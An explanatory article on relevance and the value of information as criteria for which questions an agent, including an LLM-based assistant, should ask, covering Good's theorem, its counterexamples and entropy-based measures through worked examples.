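# Relevance and utility as criteria for what an artificial agent should ask or look up

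## What do relevance and utility mean when an agent looks for information?

Relevance and utility are two standards an agent can use to decide what to find out before it acts. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it believes, such as a person, a robot, or a program built on a large language model (LLM) that can search files and ask its user questions. By the standard of utility, a question is worth asking to the extent that the agent can expect the answer to improve its decision. By the standard of relevance, a question is worth asking if its answer bears on another question or a choice, regardless of how useful the answer would be. Statisticians and decision theorists developed the utility standard. Linguists, philosophers and information scientists have done most of the work on relevance, and people who build question-asking software now borrow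 from all of these fields.

The choice of standard matters because questions use up time, money or somebody's patience. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the traveller's budget, preferred departure time and tolerance for layovers. An agent that books at once may buy the wrong ticket, and one that asks about everything is of little use. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the same difficulty in training its agents, and adds that an agent can fill some gaps by doing its own research while only the user can fill others. Many agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. Dong and colleagues object that this rule ignores how bad a mistake would be. In one of their test games, a correct guess at an animal earns a reward of 1 and a correct medical diagnosis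 earns 10, so the same degree of doubt can justify a question in the medical game but not in the animal game.

### The parts of a decision problem

The usual framework comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, and van Rooy applies it to conversation in *Relevance of Communicative acts*. A decision problem consists of a set of possible states of the world, each with a probability; a set of acts; and a utility for each act in each state, which is a number for how good the outcome would be. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the probability of each state. An agent that has to choose now should take the act with the highest expected utility.

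Suppose a robot looks after a pump, which is either sound or cracked. The robot can run it or shut it down.

| | Sound (probability 0.8) | Cracked (probability 0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running the pump is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, so a robot that must act at once runs it. If the probability of a crack is *p*, running the pump is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*. This falls to zero at *p* = 0.25, only slightly above the current 0.2, and shutting the pump down is better at any higher probability.

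When the agent gets an answer, it updates by discarding the states that the answer rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. An answer can also shift the odds without settling whether the pump is cracked. Suppose cracked pumps rattle half the time and intact ones rattle one time in ten. A rattle then raises the probability of a crack from 0.2 to about 0.56, and the robot should shut the pump. If there is no rattle, the probability falls to about 0.12, and the robot should carry on.

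Here, a question is a set of mutually exclusive answers, exactly one of which is true, rather than a sentence as in ordinary speech. *Comparing Questions and Answers*, by the same linguist under the later spelling van Rooij, traces this idea to C. L. Hamblin's 1958 argument that to know what a question means is to know what would count as an answer to it. In 1984, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof turned this into a partition, which divides all the possible states into cells that do not overlap, one for each complete answer. "Who of John and Mary is sick?" has four cells (both, neither, only John, only Mary). The reply "At least John is sick" is a partial answer because it rules out two of the four.

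Now let the robot have time for one question before it acts, and three to pick from:

- Is the pump cracked?
- Which of eight suppliers, all equally likely, made it?
- Will the operator pay a bonus of 5, for which the chance is one half, whatever the robot does?

Assume that all eight suppliers' pumps crack equally often, and that the bonus has nothing to do with the pump's condition or its maker. A full description of the state then settles the condition, the maker and the bonus, which makes 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 states. Each question cuts up the same 32 states in its own way. The question about the crack makes two cells of sixteen, the question about the supplier makes eight cells of four, and the question about the bonus again makes two cells of sixteen, though different ones. (The expected utilities of 2 and 0 leave the bonus out. Counting it would add 2.5 to both acts.)

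An LLM agent does not usually come with such a table, so Dong and colleagues have the model fill one in. The state is what the user really wants, the acts are what the agent could finally do, and the utility is how well an act fits what the user wants. The model assigns a probability to each candidate want, simulates the replies a user might give to each possible question, and re-estimates the probabilities for each reply. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent may ask only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which have a short list of mutually exclusive answers.

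### Four things called relevance

Utility has a fairly settled meaning in this literature, but writers disagree about relevance, in part because they have different properties in mind. *Relevance* (Saracevic, 2007), a review of the notion in information science, opens with a dictionary entry that defines the relevant as having a "significant and demonstrable bearing on the matter at hand". This definition is reasonable, but what counts as relevant then depends on what the matter at hand is.

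Search engines traditionally treat a document as relevant if it is on the same topic as the query. Cholvy and Roussel, in *Towards Agent-Oriented Relevant Information*, call such approaches system-oriented, because they compare information with a request and leave out what the information does for the person who made it. By this test the supplier question is relevant to the pump and the bonus question is not. A shared topic is easy to compute, but it can be a poor guide to what is worth having. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines the utility of a retrieved passage as the accuracy of a model's answer with the passage minus its accuracy without it. A passage on the right topic scores zero if the model would have answered correctly anyway, and below zero if it makes the answer less accurate. Models' own judgments of what is worth pursuing also follow topic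 only loosely. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, asked eleven LLMs to rate whether given arguments were worth pursuing for given purposes, and the ratings correlated only weakly (0.14 to 0.34) with a standard measure of similarity in meaning between argument and purpose.

Information can also be relevant to a question, in that it changes the probabilities of the question's answers. Van Rooij points out that if the question is which of John and Mary are sick, and Sue's health is independent of theirs, then learning that Sue is sick is informative but irrelevant. Relevance also depends on what the asker already knows. If someone asks what the official languages of Belgium are, the reply "the official languages of its major neighbours" answers the question for anyone who knows which countries those are and what their official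 languages are.

Cholvy and Roussel give a stricter version in logic. They count information as relevant to an agent's question if the agent wants the answer, the information is true, and the agent can deduce the answer from it using its own beliefs. A normal blood test is relevant to a doctor who wonders whether a patient has a certain disease, provided the doctor knows that a normal result rules the disease out. If the doctor doesn't know this, the result isn't relevant, even if a better-informed colleague would find it conclusive. The pump's rattle wouldn't be relevant by this standard, because it makes a crack more likely but doesn't prove there is one. Neither version mentions utilities or depends on why the agent wants to know.

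A third property is decision relevance, which a question has if at least one of its answers would change which act is best. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a set of 43 planning tasks, called Ask2Decide, around this property. In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles, and a human or simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. One such fact is that Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Another is that Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call this second kind of fact a twin. The four models they tested uncovered the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the twins.

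Another of their tasks shows that a fact can greatly affect the outcome without affecting the choice. A planner blends candy from several ingredients. At the true prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. An outdated price for glucose syrup would make it look like $3,250, but the best blend is the same at either price, so the planner loses nothing by not asking and earns $2,800 either way. Like the robot's bonus, the true glucose price changes the payoff but not the best choice, though it lowers the payoff instead of raising it. An outdated price for maltose would make the profit look like $5,110, and correcting that price does change the best blend.

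Information can change which choice is best even when it is irrelevant to the question the choice seems to depend on. Van Rooij gives an example. John will enjoy tonight's party only if Mary comes, and there is an even chance that she will. If she comes, he will tell her that he loves her, and she is as likely to accept him as to turn him down. Going is worth 12 to him if she comes and accepts him, 2 if she comes and turns him down, and 0 if she stays away. Staying at home is worth 0 if she comes and 8 if she does not. Going therefore has an expected utility of 3.5 and staying 4, so John stays at home. Suppose he then learns that Mary would accept him. The chance that she comes is still one half, so the news is irrelevant to whether she will come, but it raises the expected utility of going to 6, so he should now go.

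The last of the four senses comes from relevance theory, an account of human communication. In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) call an input relevant to someone when processing it makes a worthwhile difference to that person's picture of the world, for instance by settling a doubt or supporting a true conclusion. An input is more relevant the greater these effects are and the less effort it takes to process. For example, a guest who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken might ring the host to ask about the menu. The host could truthfully reply that there will be meat, that there will be chicken, or that either there will be chicken or seven squared minus three is not 46. All three replies are relevant, but "chicken" is the most relevant. It is more relevant than "meat" because it implies everything "meat" does and more. It is more relevant than the third reply because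 the two are logically equivalent, but the guest reaches the conclusion with less work.

Wilson and Sperber treat relevance as comparative rather than quantitative because they doubt that anyone could put numbers on all the effects and efforts involved. Their notion differs from decision-relevance in that a conclusion can be worthwhile without affecting a choice, and effort reduces relevance itself. Decision theorists normally calculate an answer's value first and then subtract the cost of asking, as Dong and colleagues do.

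### One criterion or two?

A well-known approach defines decision-relevance in terms of utility. A question's value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning the answer minus the expected utility of choosing now. Van Rooy proposes that a question is relevant if and only if this value is above zero.

The proposal works because a question's value is the average, over its possible answers, of what the agent gains by being able to change its act. The gain from an answer is the expected utility of the act that is now best minus that of the act that was best before, both calculated with the updated probabilities. This gain is never negative, because the agent can keep its old act, and it is positive only if another act has become better. The question's value is therefore zero exactly when no answer would give the agent a reason to switch. (If an answer moved the probability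 of a crack to exactly 0.25, the two acts would tie and switching would gain nothing.) On this reading, a question could change the choice exactly when it has positive value, so relevance and utility are not competing criteria.

Benz, in *On Relevance Scale Approaches*, also uses "relevance" for the value of information to a decision problem, as is usual in decision theory, but argues that such measures do not explain how people choose what to say. Tang and colleagues call a fact relevant when its regret is above zero. Regret is the loss that even the safest plan may incur if the planner does not know whether the fact holds, on a scale that runs up to 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. It is based on the worse of the two cases and needs no probabilities, but like the value of information, it is zero when one plan is best either way. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a slightly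 wider condition, under which an answer has no positive information value if it leaves unchanged the agent's beliefs, what the agent has authority to do, and the values of its later actions. Including authority is useful because a user who answers "yes, you may" can make a new act available, which a decision problem with a fixed list of acts cannot represent.

A threshold at zero discards information about how much a fact matters. In the vehicle task, the deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for a planner that knows only the records and 0.007 for one that already knows all the other hidden facts. The deadline counts as relevant in both cases, but in the second it is barely worth asking about. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of zero for the first planner and 0.141 for the second. For a given state of knowledge, relevance in this sense can separate questions that might help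 from those that cannot, but an agent that wants to rank the ones that might help also has to estimate how much each would help.

The more serious difficulty is that the definition requires a decision problem, and an agent may not have one. De Lima and Yang give the example of a recruiter, who might ask whether a candidate is willing to relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. Each answer can supply one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, but only the answer about relocation is of much use. This is an argument against choosing questions by the amount of information alone. But De Lima and Yang do not conclude that recruiters should choose by the value of information instead, because an open-ended interview may not serve any particular decision. If a candidate turns out to have worked at NASA, for example,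 the recruiter can ask questions that nobody had planned. A defender of the single criterion can reply that the recruiter is deciding whom to hire, and that relocation matters because it affects that decision. The reply seems right about recruiters. It is less convincing for oral historians, another of De Lima and Yang's cases, because it is hard to say what choice their interviews are supposed to inform. Even van Rooy treats inquiries, where only the truth is at stake, as a separate kind of conversation and measures relevance there by the reduction of uncertainty.

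Three disputes remain. The first is whether an agent that can ask only a limited number of questions should rank them by how much uncertainty they would remove or by how much they would improve its decisions, given that only the latter needs a utility function. The second is whether relevance needs its own measure, or whether "value above zero" already captures what was worth keeping in the notion. The third arises from a suspicion that some measures of utility favour good news. Benz sets out two scores for an answer. One compares the new best act with the old one, both judged after the answer, while the other compares the agent's best expected utility before and after the answer. If the robot learns that the operator will pay the bonus, it runs the pump exactly as it would have done but expects a better result, so the answer's value is zero on the first score and positive on the second.

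## How is the expected benefit of a question calculated, and when can free information do harm?

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, credits the formula for a question's value of information to David Blackwell (1951), to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and to Ronald Howard (1966). An agent can work out the value in four steps:

1. Find the act with the highest expected utility on present probabilities, and note that figure.
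2. For each possible answer, update the probabilities and find the act that would then be best.
3. Average the expected utilities of those best acts, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
4. Subtract the figure from step 1.

Suppose the robot can ask whether the pump is cracked. Without an answer, its best act is to run the pump, which is worth 2. If the answer is "sound" (probability 0.8), the robot runs the pump and gets 10. If the answer is "cracked", it shuts the pump down and gets 0. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The question is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6, and the robot should be willing to give up as much as 6 for the answer. This is the value of perfect information, meaning information that is always correct. The engineering course *ECE 307* likens the source of such information to a clairvoyant. Nothing the robot could learn before it chooses is worth more than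 6 in this problem.

The question about the supplier is worth nothing. Each of the eight answers leaves the chance of a crack at 0.2, so running the pump is still best and still worth 2. The question about the bonus is also worth nothing, though its answers change what the robot expects. With the bonus counted, running the pump is worth 7 after a yes and 2 after a no, which averages 4.5, the same as running it without asking.

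Most real observations are fallible, and statisticians call the information they provide sample information. The robot could listen for a rattle, which it will hear with probability 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. After a rattle it shuts the pump down and gets 0. After silence it runs the pump, which is then worth about 5.12. The average is 0.82 × 5.12, or 4.2, which is 2.2 more than the robot can expect without listening. Counting only the cases where listening changes the act gives the same figure. There is a 0.10 probability that the pump is cracked and rattles, in which case the robot avoids a loss of 30. There is a 0.08 probability that the pump is sound but rattles, in which case the robot needlessly gives up a gain of 10. The net benefit is 0.10 × 30 − 0.08 × 10 = 2.2. So an observation can be worth making even if it leads to a worse outcome nearly half the times it changes the act.

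The value also depends on how close the two acts are in expected utility. If the probability of a crack were 0.01, knowing the pump's condition would be worth only 0.3, because the robot would almost always run the pump anyway. The value peaks at 7.5 when the probability is 0.25, where the two acts have equal expected utility.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that free information never lowers expected utility. He wanted to explain why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence to those based on less. Wheeler recounts in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that Savage had already given the informal reason, which is that a person who makes an observation is "free to ignore" it.

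The proof is short. Write P(*e*) for the probability of an answer *e*, and EU(*a* | *e*) for the expected utility of an act *a* after that answer. An act's expected utility now equals the average of its expected utilities after the various answers. The two options are therefore worth:

- choosing now: max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) EU(*a* | *e*)
- asking first: Σ P(*e*) × max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)

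Let *a*\* be the act that is best now. After any answer, the best act is at least as good as *a*\*, because *a*\* is still available. Multiplying by the probability of each answer and adding up gives the theorem: the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the average. (Schwarz's blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has the inequality backwards in one sentence, though the argument there needs it this way round.)

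Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing a tax regime to maximise national income. If it can give each state the regime that suits that state best, national income cannot be lower than under a single uniform regime, because the government could still choose the uniform regime for any state.

De Lara (2026) uses a geometrical version of the argument in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*. In the robot's case, the graph of best expected utility against the probability of a crack falls in a straight line from 10 to 0 as the probability rises from 0 to 0.25, then stays flat. Any such graph is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, one for each act, so it can only bend upwards. An answer moves the robot's belief to one of several points whose average is the starting point, and a straight line between two points on the graph never runs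 below it. At a probability of 0.2, the line joining the two ends is at 8 and the graph is at 2, so the value is again 6.

### Ranking questions for every purpose

Good's theorem compares asking a question with asking nothing. Which of two questions is better usually depends on what the agent is trying to do. Suppose the robot's job were to send a warranty claim to the pump's maker, with a payoff of 8 for the right supplier and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing would yield 1 on average and knowing the supplier would yield 8, so the supplier question would be worth 7 and the question about the crack would be worth nothing.

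The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner showed that one question is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when it is at least as fine. A question is at least as fine as another if a complete answer to it always settles the other, so that each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other. For example, "Who made the pump, and is it cracked?" has sixteen cells and is finer than either of its parts.

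Half of this follows from Good's theorem. An agent with the finer answer also has the coarser one, and the extra detail cannot lower its expected utility. For the other half, if question Q is not at least as fine as question R, then some two states, *s* and *t*, share a cell of Q but lie in different cells of R. Suppose both states have positive probability and the agent must choose between two acts. One pays 1 in *s* and −1 in *t*, the other pays −1 in *s* and 1 in *t*, and both pay 0 everywhere else. An agent that knows the answer to R can get 1 in either state. An agent that knows only the answer to Q has to take the same act in both, so it gets 1 in one state and −1 in the other, which makes R worth more in this decision problem.

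Blackwell had proved a counterpart for noisy observations in 1951. One observation is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if someone could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first. Listening to the pump directly is therefore always at least as good as listening through a microphone that sometimes cuts out. Most pairs of observations and most pairs of questions are not related in this way, so an agent needs a utility function to rank them.

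The value of a question also depends on which acts are available. If the robot had a third act, a repair worth 9 whether or not the pump is cracked, it would choose the repair if it didn't know the pump's condition. Knowing the condition would raise its expected utility only from 9 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, so the value of the question would fall from 6 to 0.8. De Lara proves that all information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in a second only if the first amounts to the second plus a separate choice whose payoff is added on. Adding options to the same choice doesn't guarantee that information will remain at least as valuable.

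### Answers that change the payoffs

Good's proof is valid, but each of its assumptions can fail, and free information can do harm only when at least one does. The proof assumes that knowing the answer does not change what an act is worth in a given state, and that asking does not change the state. It also assumes that the agent will learn exactly which of several mutually exclusive answers is true, that it is certain to update its probabilities correctly, and that it ranks acts by expected utility.

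*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts a case from the philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. Before choosing, she can read a plot summary that names the villain. Reading it would spoil the novel and lead her to take the biography, so she is better off choosing without it.

The usual reply is that this information is not free. Ahmed and Salow take "free" to exclude anything the agent counts as a drawback, and spoiled suspense is a drawback. One can also treat reading the novel in suspense and reading it knowing who the villain is as different acts, so that the summary removes an option. Either reply saves the theorem but narrows it, because it no longer covers anyone who cares about what she knows as well as about what happens. The objection does not apply to the pump robot, whose payoffs do not depend on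 what it knows.

### Agents that may mishandle the answer

Neth's objection applies to a wider range of agents. The proof assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalise (update correctly). Neth argues that no agent should be certain of this, because people commit well-known fallacies and any physical system, including an AI, can malfunction.

In Neth's simplest case, Ann knows that a fair coin will be tossed twice. She can decline to bet or bet on the second toss, winning $1 or losing $2. Declining is best, because the bet has an expected value of −$0.50. She can first see the result of the first toss, which is no evidence about the second. But she gives probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy if she sees it, which would make her 90% sure that the second toss will differ from the first. She would then take the bet. By her current beliefs, seeing the first toss is worth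 −ε/2 dollars, so she should choose not to see it.

The information can be useful and still not worth having. In another case the coin has an unknown bias, and after one head Ann should think another head has a probability of 2/3. She can bet $1 at even odds, or take a riskier bet that wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she takes the even bet after seeing the first toss and expects to gain 1/3. If she becomes overconfident, she takes the risky bet, which is worth −2. The first toss is then worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative once ε exceeds 1/7. (Neth has her overconfidence reach 0.9, but at exactly that figure the two bets tie, so the example needs her to be slightly surer still.)

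Neth proves that, for any agent that is not certain it will update correctly, some free information has negative value for some set of options. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are not systematically related to which act is best. Under the same assumption, doubts about updating can never raise the value of information. To allow for these doubts, an agent should estimate which act it would choose after each answer and evaluate that act using its current probabilities. If there is a 5% chance that hearing the supplier's name would make the robot shut the pump down for no good reason, the supplier question is worth −0.1 instead of 0. Retrieved passages that make a language model's answers less accurate may do harm in much the same way.

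A defender of Good can blame the updating rather than the information. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, state the principle only for ideal cases, in which the agent is certain to process the evidence rationally. Neth accepts that agents ought to conditionalise but denies that they should therefore be certain they will. Both positions seem right, and they are compatible. The disagreement is about how much the ideal case tells us about real agents. Neth mentions that this matters for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 model of how to make AI agents always defer to humans, which relies on information never having negative value.

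### Evidence the agent cannot fully identify

Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one either way. She is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the position is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Before she looks, each bet is worth 50 cents, so she declines both. If she looks when the hand points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the bet on even seems worth 67 cents, and she buys it and loses. If the hand points to an even number, she buys the bet on odd and loses that. She knows all this in advance, so she knows that a free look would cost her 60 cents.

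She cannot correct the mistake because she does not know exactly what she has learned. If she knew that she had narrowed the hand's position down to 52, 53 or 54, she could work out that it was at 53. The things she might learn also overlap, whereas Good's proof requires mutually exclusive answers.

One reply is that the case is misdescribed because people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to refute this claim, but they argue that it is far from obvious, whereas "look before you leap, if looking is free" was supposed to be a platitude.

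Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, gives a case that does not depend on the margin of error. An agent is 99% confident that a wall is red and made of sandalwood. It gives a 0.5% chance each to white sandalwood under red light and to red ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it, and has ruled out the two tricks occurring together. Das assumes that working senses provide evidence about the wall itself, not just about how it looks and smells. If the wall is white, the agent learns by smell that it is sandalwood, but it learns nothing about the colour and cannot tell that its eyes have failed. Having ruled out ordinary wood, it becomes about 99.5% confident that the wall is red sandalwood. The same happens if the wood is ordinary, and if the wall really is red sandalwood, the agent's confidence rises to 100%. Its confidence therefore rises whatever the wall is like, which is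 what Das means by a biased inquiry.

Bias of this kind costs money. Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and 0 otherwise, and a sure payment of 0.9925. It now values the bet at 0.99, so it prefers the sure payment. After inspecting the wall, it is certain to prefer the bet. By its current estimate, inspecting the wall therefore means exchanging 0.9925 for a bet worth 0.99.

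Defenders can respond in several ways. The philosopher Kevin Dorst holds that if two possible bodies of evidence overlap, one must contain the other, which rules the case out. Das finds this arbitrary, since a fault in someone's eyesight should not prevent her from getting evidence through smell. Defenders could also give up conditionalising, but then an agent might have evidence that guarantees a conclusion and still not be certain of it. Or they could say that evidence concerns only appearances, such as "the wall looks red". Das objects that it is then unclear what entitles anyone to think that appearances are a good guide to the world.

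That last reply is more promising for a machine than for a person. A robot can record "the camera reported red" instead of "the wall is red", and treat the camera as a device with a known error rate. The camera gives exactly one report each time, so the possible reports are mutually exclusive and Good's proof applies. In Das's case, the robot would get the same two reports whatever the wall was like, so its confidence would stay at 99%. The designer can get the error rate from tests, though a philosopher worried about scepticism cannot assume that this is possible.

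### Aversion to risk

An agent that dislikes risk can have reason to refuse free information even if it updates perfectly. Expected utility theory allows some caution, since a second $1,000 can be worth less than the first, but many people are more cautious than it permits. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule for them. It ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best, starts with the utility of the worst, and adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability instead, so a gain it has a 50% chance of getting counts for only a quarter of its value.

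Campbell-Moore and Salow apply this to two lotteries with 100 equally likely tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky lottery | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

If utility equals money, the cautious agent values the safe lottery at 1,000 and the risky one at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so it prefers the safe one. Suppose it can first find out whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the risky lottery is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore gives the agent the same chances as taking the risky lottery, so it would pay up to $9.90 not to find out.

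Many decision theorists see this refusal of free information as a good reason to reject such rules. The economist Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that the problem affects not only Buchak's rule but any theory in which outcomes shared by two options can influence the choice between them, provided the agent foresees its own later choices. Neth replies that the objection is weaker than it looks, because under expected utility theory, agents who doubt their own updating should also refuse free information.

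Another defence is for the agent to be resolute, so that it looks at the ticket number but keeps to its plan and takes the safe lottery anyway. This removes the harm, though mostly because the information no longer affects the agent's choice. Buchak suggests instead that avoiding evidence can be a sensible way for an agent to get what it wants and still be a failure of inquiry. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that it need not be a failure of inquiry either, if the agent is just as cautious about the accuracy of its beliefs. Suppose the agent is 65% confident of something and knows that some evidence will move it to 70% or 60%. The evidence might move it away from the truth, and if the agent squares probabilities as above, that risk outweighs the expected gain in accuracy.

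A similar conflict arises for agents whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability. Wheeler would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, would sell one for no less than 90, and has no fair price in between. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem fails for such agents under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue that an agent that represents its uncertainty by a set of probability measures is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information, because new information can make it more uncertain. Defenders of the theorem can insist on precise probabilities, but then they must explain where the numbers come from.

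Ahmed and Salow look for a principle that holds in both the clock and lottery cases. They propose that a rational agent will make its act *depend* on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. Suppose someone fits the pump with a relay that cuts the power if the casing is cracked. The robot can leave the relay on and press "run", which is worth 8, the same as if it had known the pump's condition, though it has learned nothing. This kind of dependence cannot do harm, because the agent can always choose to do the same thing whatever the answer. Asking a question is a good idea when it makes the agent's act depend on the answer in the same way. The woman with the clock wants her bet to depend on the position of the hand, but looking makes it depend on the position in the wrong way.

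### Other people who know that the agent knows

Having information can harm an agent when others react to it. Wheeler takes an example from the economist Martin Osborne, in which two states are equally likely. Player 1 can cooperate or withdraw, and at the same time Player 2 can play safe or bet on one of the states. The original payoffs leave one number unspecified, and the table uses the value most favourable to an informed Player 2 that the example allows. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

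| | Player 2 plays safe | Player 2 bets on the true state | Player 2 bets on the false state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 withdraws | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 |

If neither player knows the state, Player 2 does best to play safe, since a blind bet is worth only 1.5 if Player 1 cooperates and 0.75 if Player 1 withdraws. Player 1 therefore cooperates, and both get 2. If Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows this, Player 2 will bet on the true state, so Player 1 withdraws and Player 2 gets 1.5. If Player 2 could learn the state in secret, Player 1 would still cooperate and Player 2 would get 3. Compared with not knowing the state, Player 2 therefore gains 1 by learning it secretly but loses 0.5 if Player 1 knows. An earlier note in operations research, *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions*, likewise found that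 acquiring information publicly can make its value negative.

Osborne thinks free information can do harm only in games. A person who decides alone can ignore what she learns, but a player cannot make the others ignore that she has learned it. Good's theorem still holds on this reading, because it assumes that observing something does not affect any event on which an act's success depends, and Player 1's move is such an event. Wheeler agrees about the game but thinks Osborne is wrong about people who decide alone, because of the trouble with imprecise probabilities.

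*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a related case in which free information does harm even without an opponent. A psychologist correctly predicts which of two boxes a woman would pick without any evidence, and puts a dollar in that box. A friend then offers her a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. She gets the dollar if she leaves the note unread, but can expect only 90 cents if she reads and follows it. The usual calculation still values the note at 40 cents, because it gives each box an even chance of holding the dollar. Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has also acted in advance, creates further problems for agents that follow evidential decision theory.

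### Questions that pay only together

If the agent can ask several questions before acting, the value of the first depends on what it would ask next after each answer. With 20 yes-or-no questions to choose from and time for five, there are nearly 60 million possible sequences of questions and answers. An agent that looks only one question ahead needs to compute 40 updated beliefs, two for each question. The difference matters a great deal if each update requires a call to a language model. The common shortcut is to rate every question as if it were the last, ask the best one if its expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking, and then repeat the process.

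This one-step approximation can go badly wrong. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) mentions a game in which an agent earns 100 for guessing a number between 1 and 100. The agent can find the number with seven yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. A blind guess is worth 1 on average, so the seven questions together are worth 99. But after any single question, whether "Is it above 50?" or "Is it 17?", the best guess is worth 2 on average, so the one-step value of either question is 1. An agent that uses the approximation can't tell a good opening question from a poor one, and if each question costs 2 it won't ask any, even though all seven would cost only 14.

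A question can be essential even if its one-step value is zero. Suppose a different pump works only if its two valves are in the same position, and each valve is equally likely to be open or shut. Running the pump earns 10 if they match and loses 30 if they don't, so the robot leaves it off. If the robot learns the position of one valve, the chance of a match is still one half, so it still leaves the pump off. If it learns both, it can run the pump whenever they match, for an expected gain of 5. Similarly, the 25-minute ride limit in Tang and colleagues' vehicle task mattered only to a planner that already knew the other hidden facts.

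Halpern and colleagues find another gap in the standard calculation, which ignores the effort of computation. If a secret number is locked in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, someone who learns the first 20 digits knows no more about the number than before, so the usual formula gives those digits no value. But they cut the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. Halpern and colleagues include that effort in the agent's utility, which gives the half-combination a positive value. Under the same approach, an agent can be rational to use a quick rule that is usually right instead of a slow one that is always right.

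An agent can partly avoid the one-step problem by valuing several questions together as a single finer question. This gives the right answer for the two valves. But 20 questions form more than a million possible combinations, so the agent also needs a way to guess which questions belong together before calculating their value.

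## How can relevance be measured without a utility function?

An agent that has probabilities but no utilities cannot calculate the value of information, but it can still calculate how much it would learn about a subject from an answer. There are several ways to do this, and they give different results even in the pump example.

### Uncertainty removed

Most of these measures come from the information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain an agent is about a question. For a target question *T* with possible answers *t*, the entropy in bits is

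H(*T*) = Σ P(*t*) × log₂(1/P(*t*))

The logarithm is larger for less probable answers, so entropy is an agent's average surprise on learning the truth. Van Rooy, in *Utility, informativity and protocols*, interprets it as the number of yes-or-no questions the agent would expect to need to find the answer. Three such questions can identify one of eight equally likely suppliers, so the entropy of the supplier question is 3 bits. The interpretation is only approximate when the probabilities are uneven. The entropy of the pump's condition is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. It would be 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, if the probability of a crack were 0.5.

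Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's idea to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. The information gain of a question *Q* about a target *T* is the target's entropy now minus its average entropy after the answer:

IG(*Q*, *T*) = H(*T*) − Σ P(*q*) × H(*T* | *q*)

Asking whether the pump is cracked removes all 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its condition. Listening for a rattle removes about 0.1 bits on average. The supplier question yields 3 bits about the supplier but none about the pump's condition. The robot therefore has to specify what it is trying to learn about before it can compare these options.

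Information gain is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two questions are independent. It is also symmetric, so on average the robot learns as much about whether the pump is cracked by finding out whether it rattles as it would learn about whether the pump rattles by finding out whether it is cracked.

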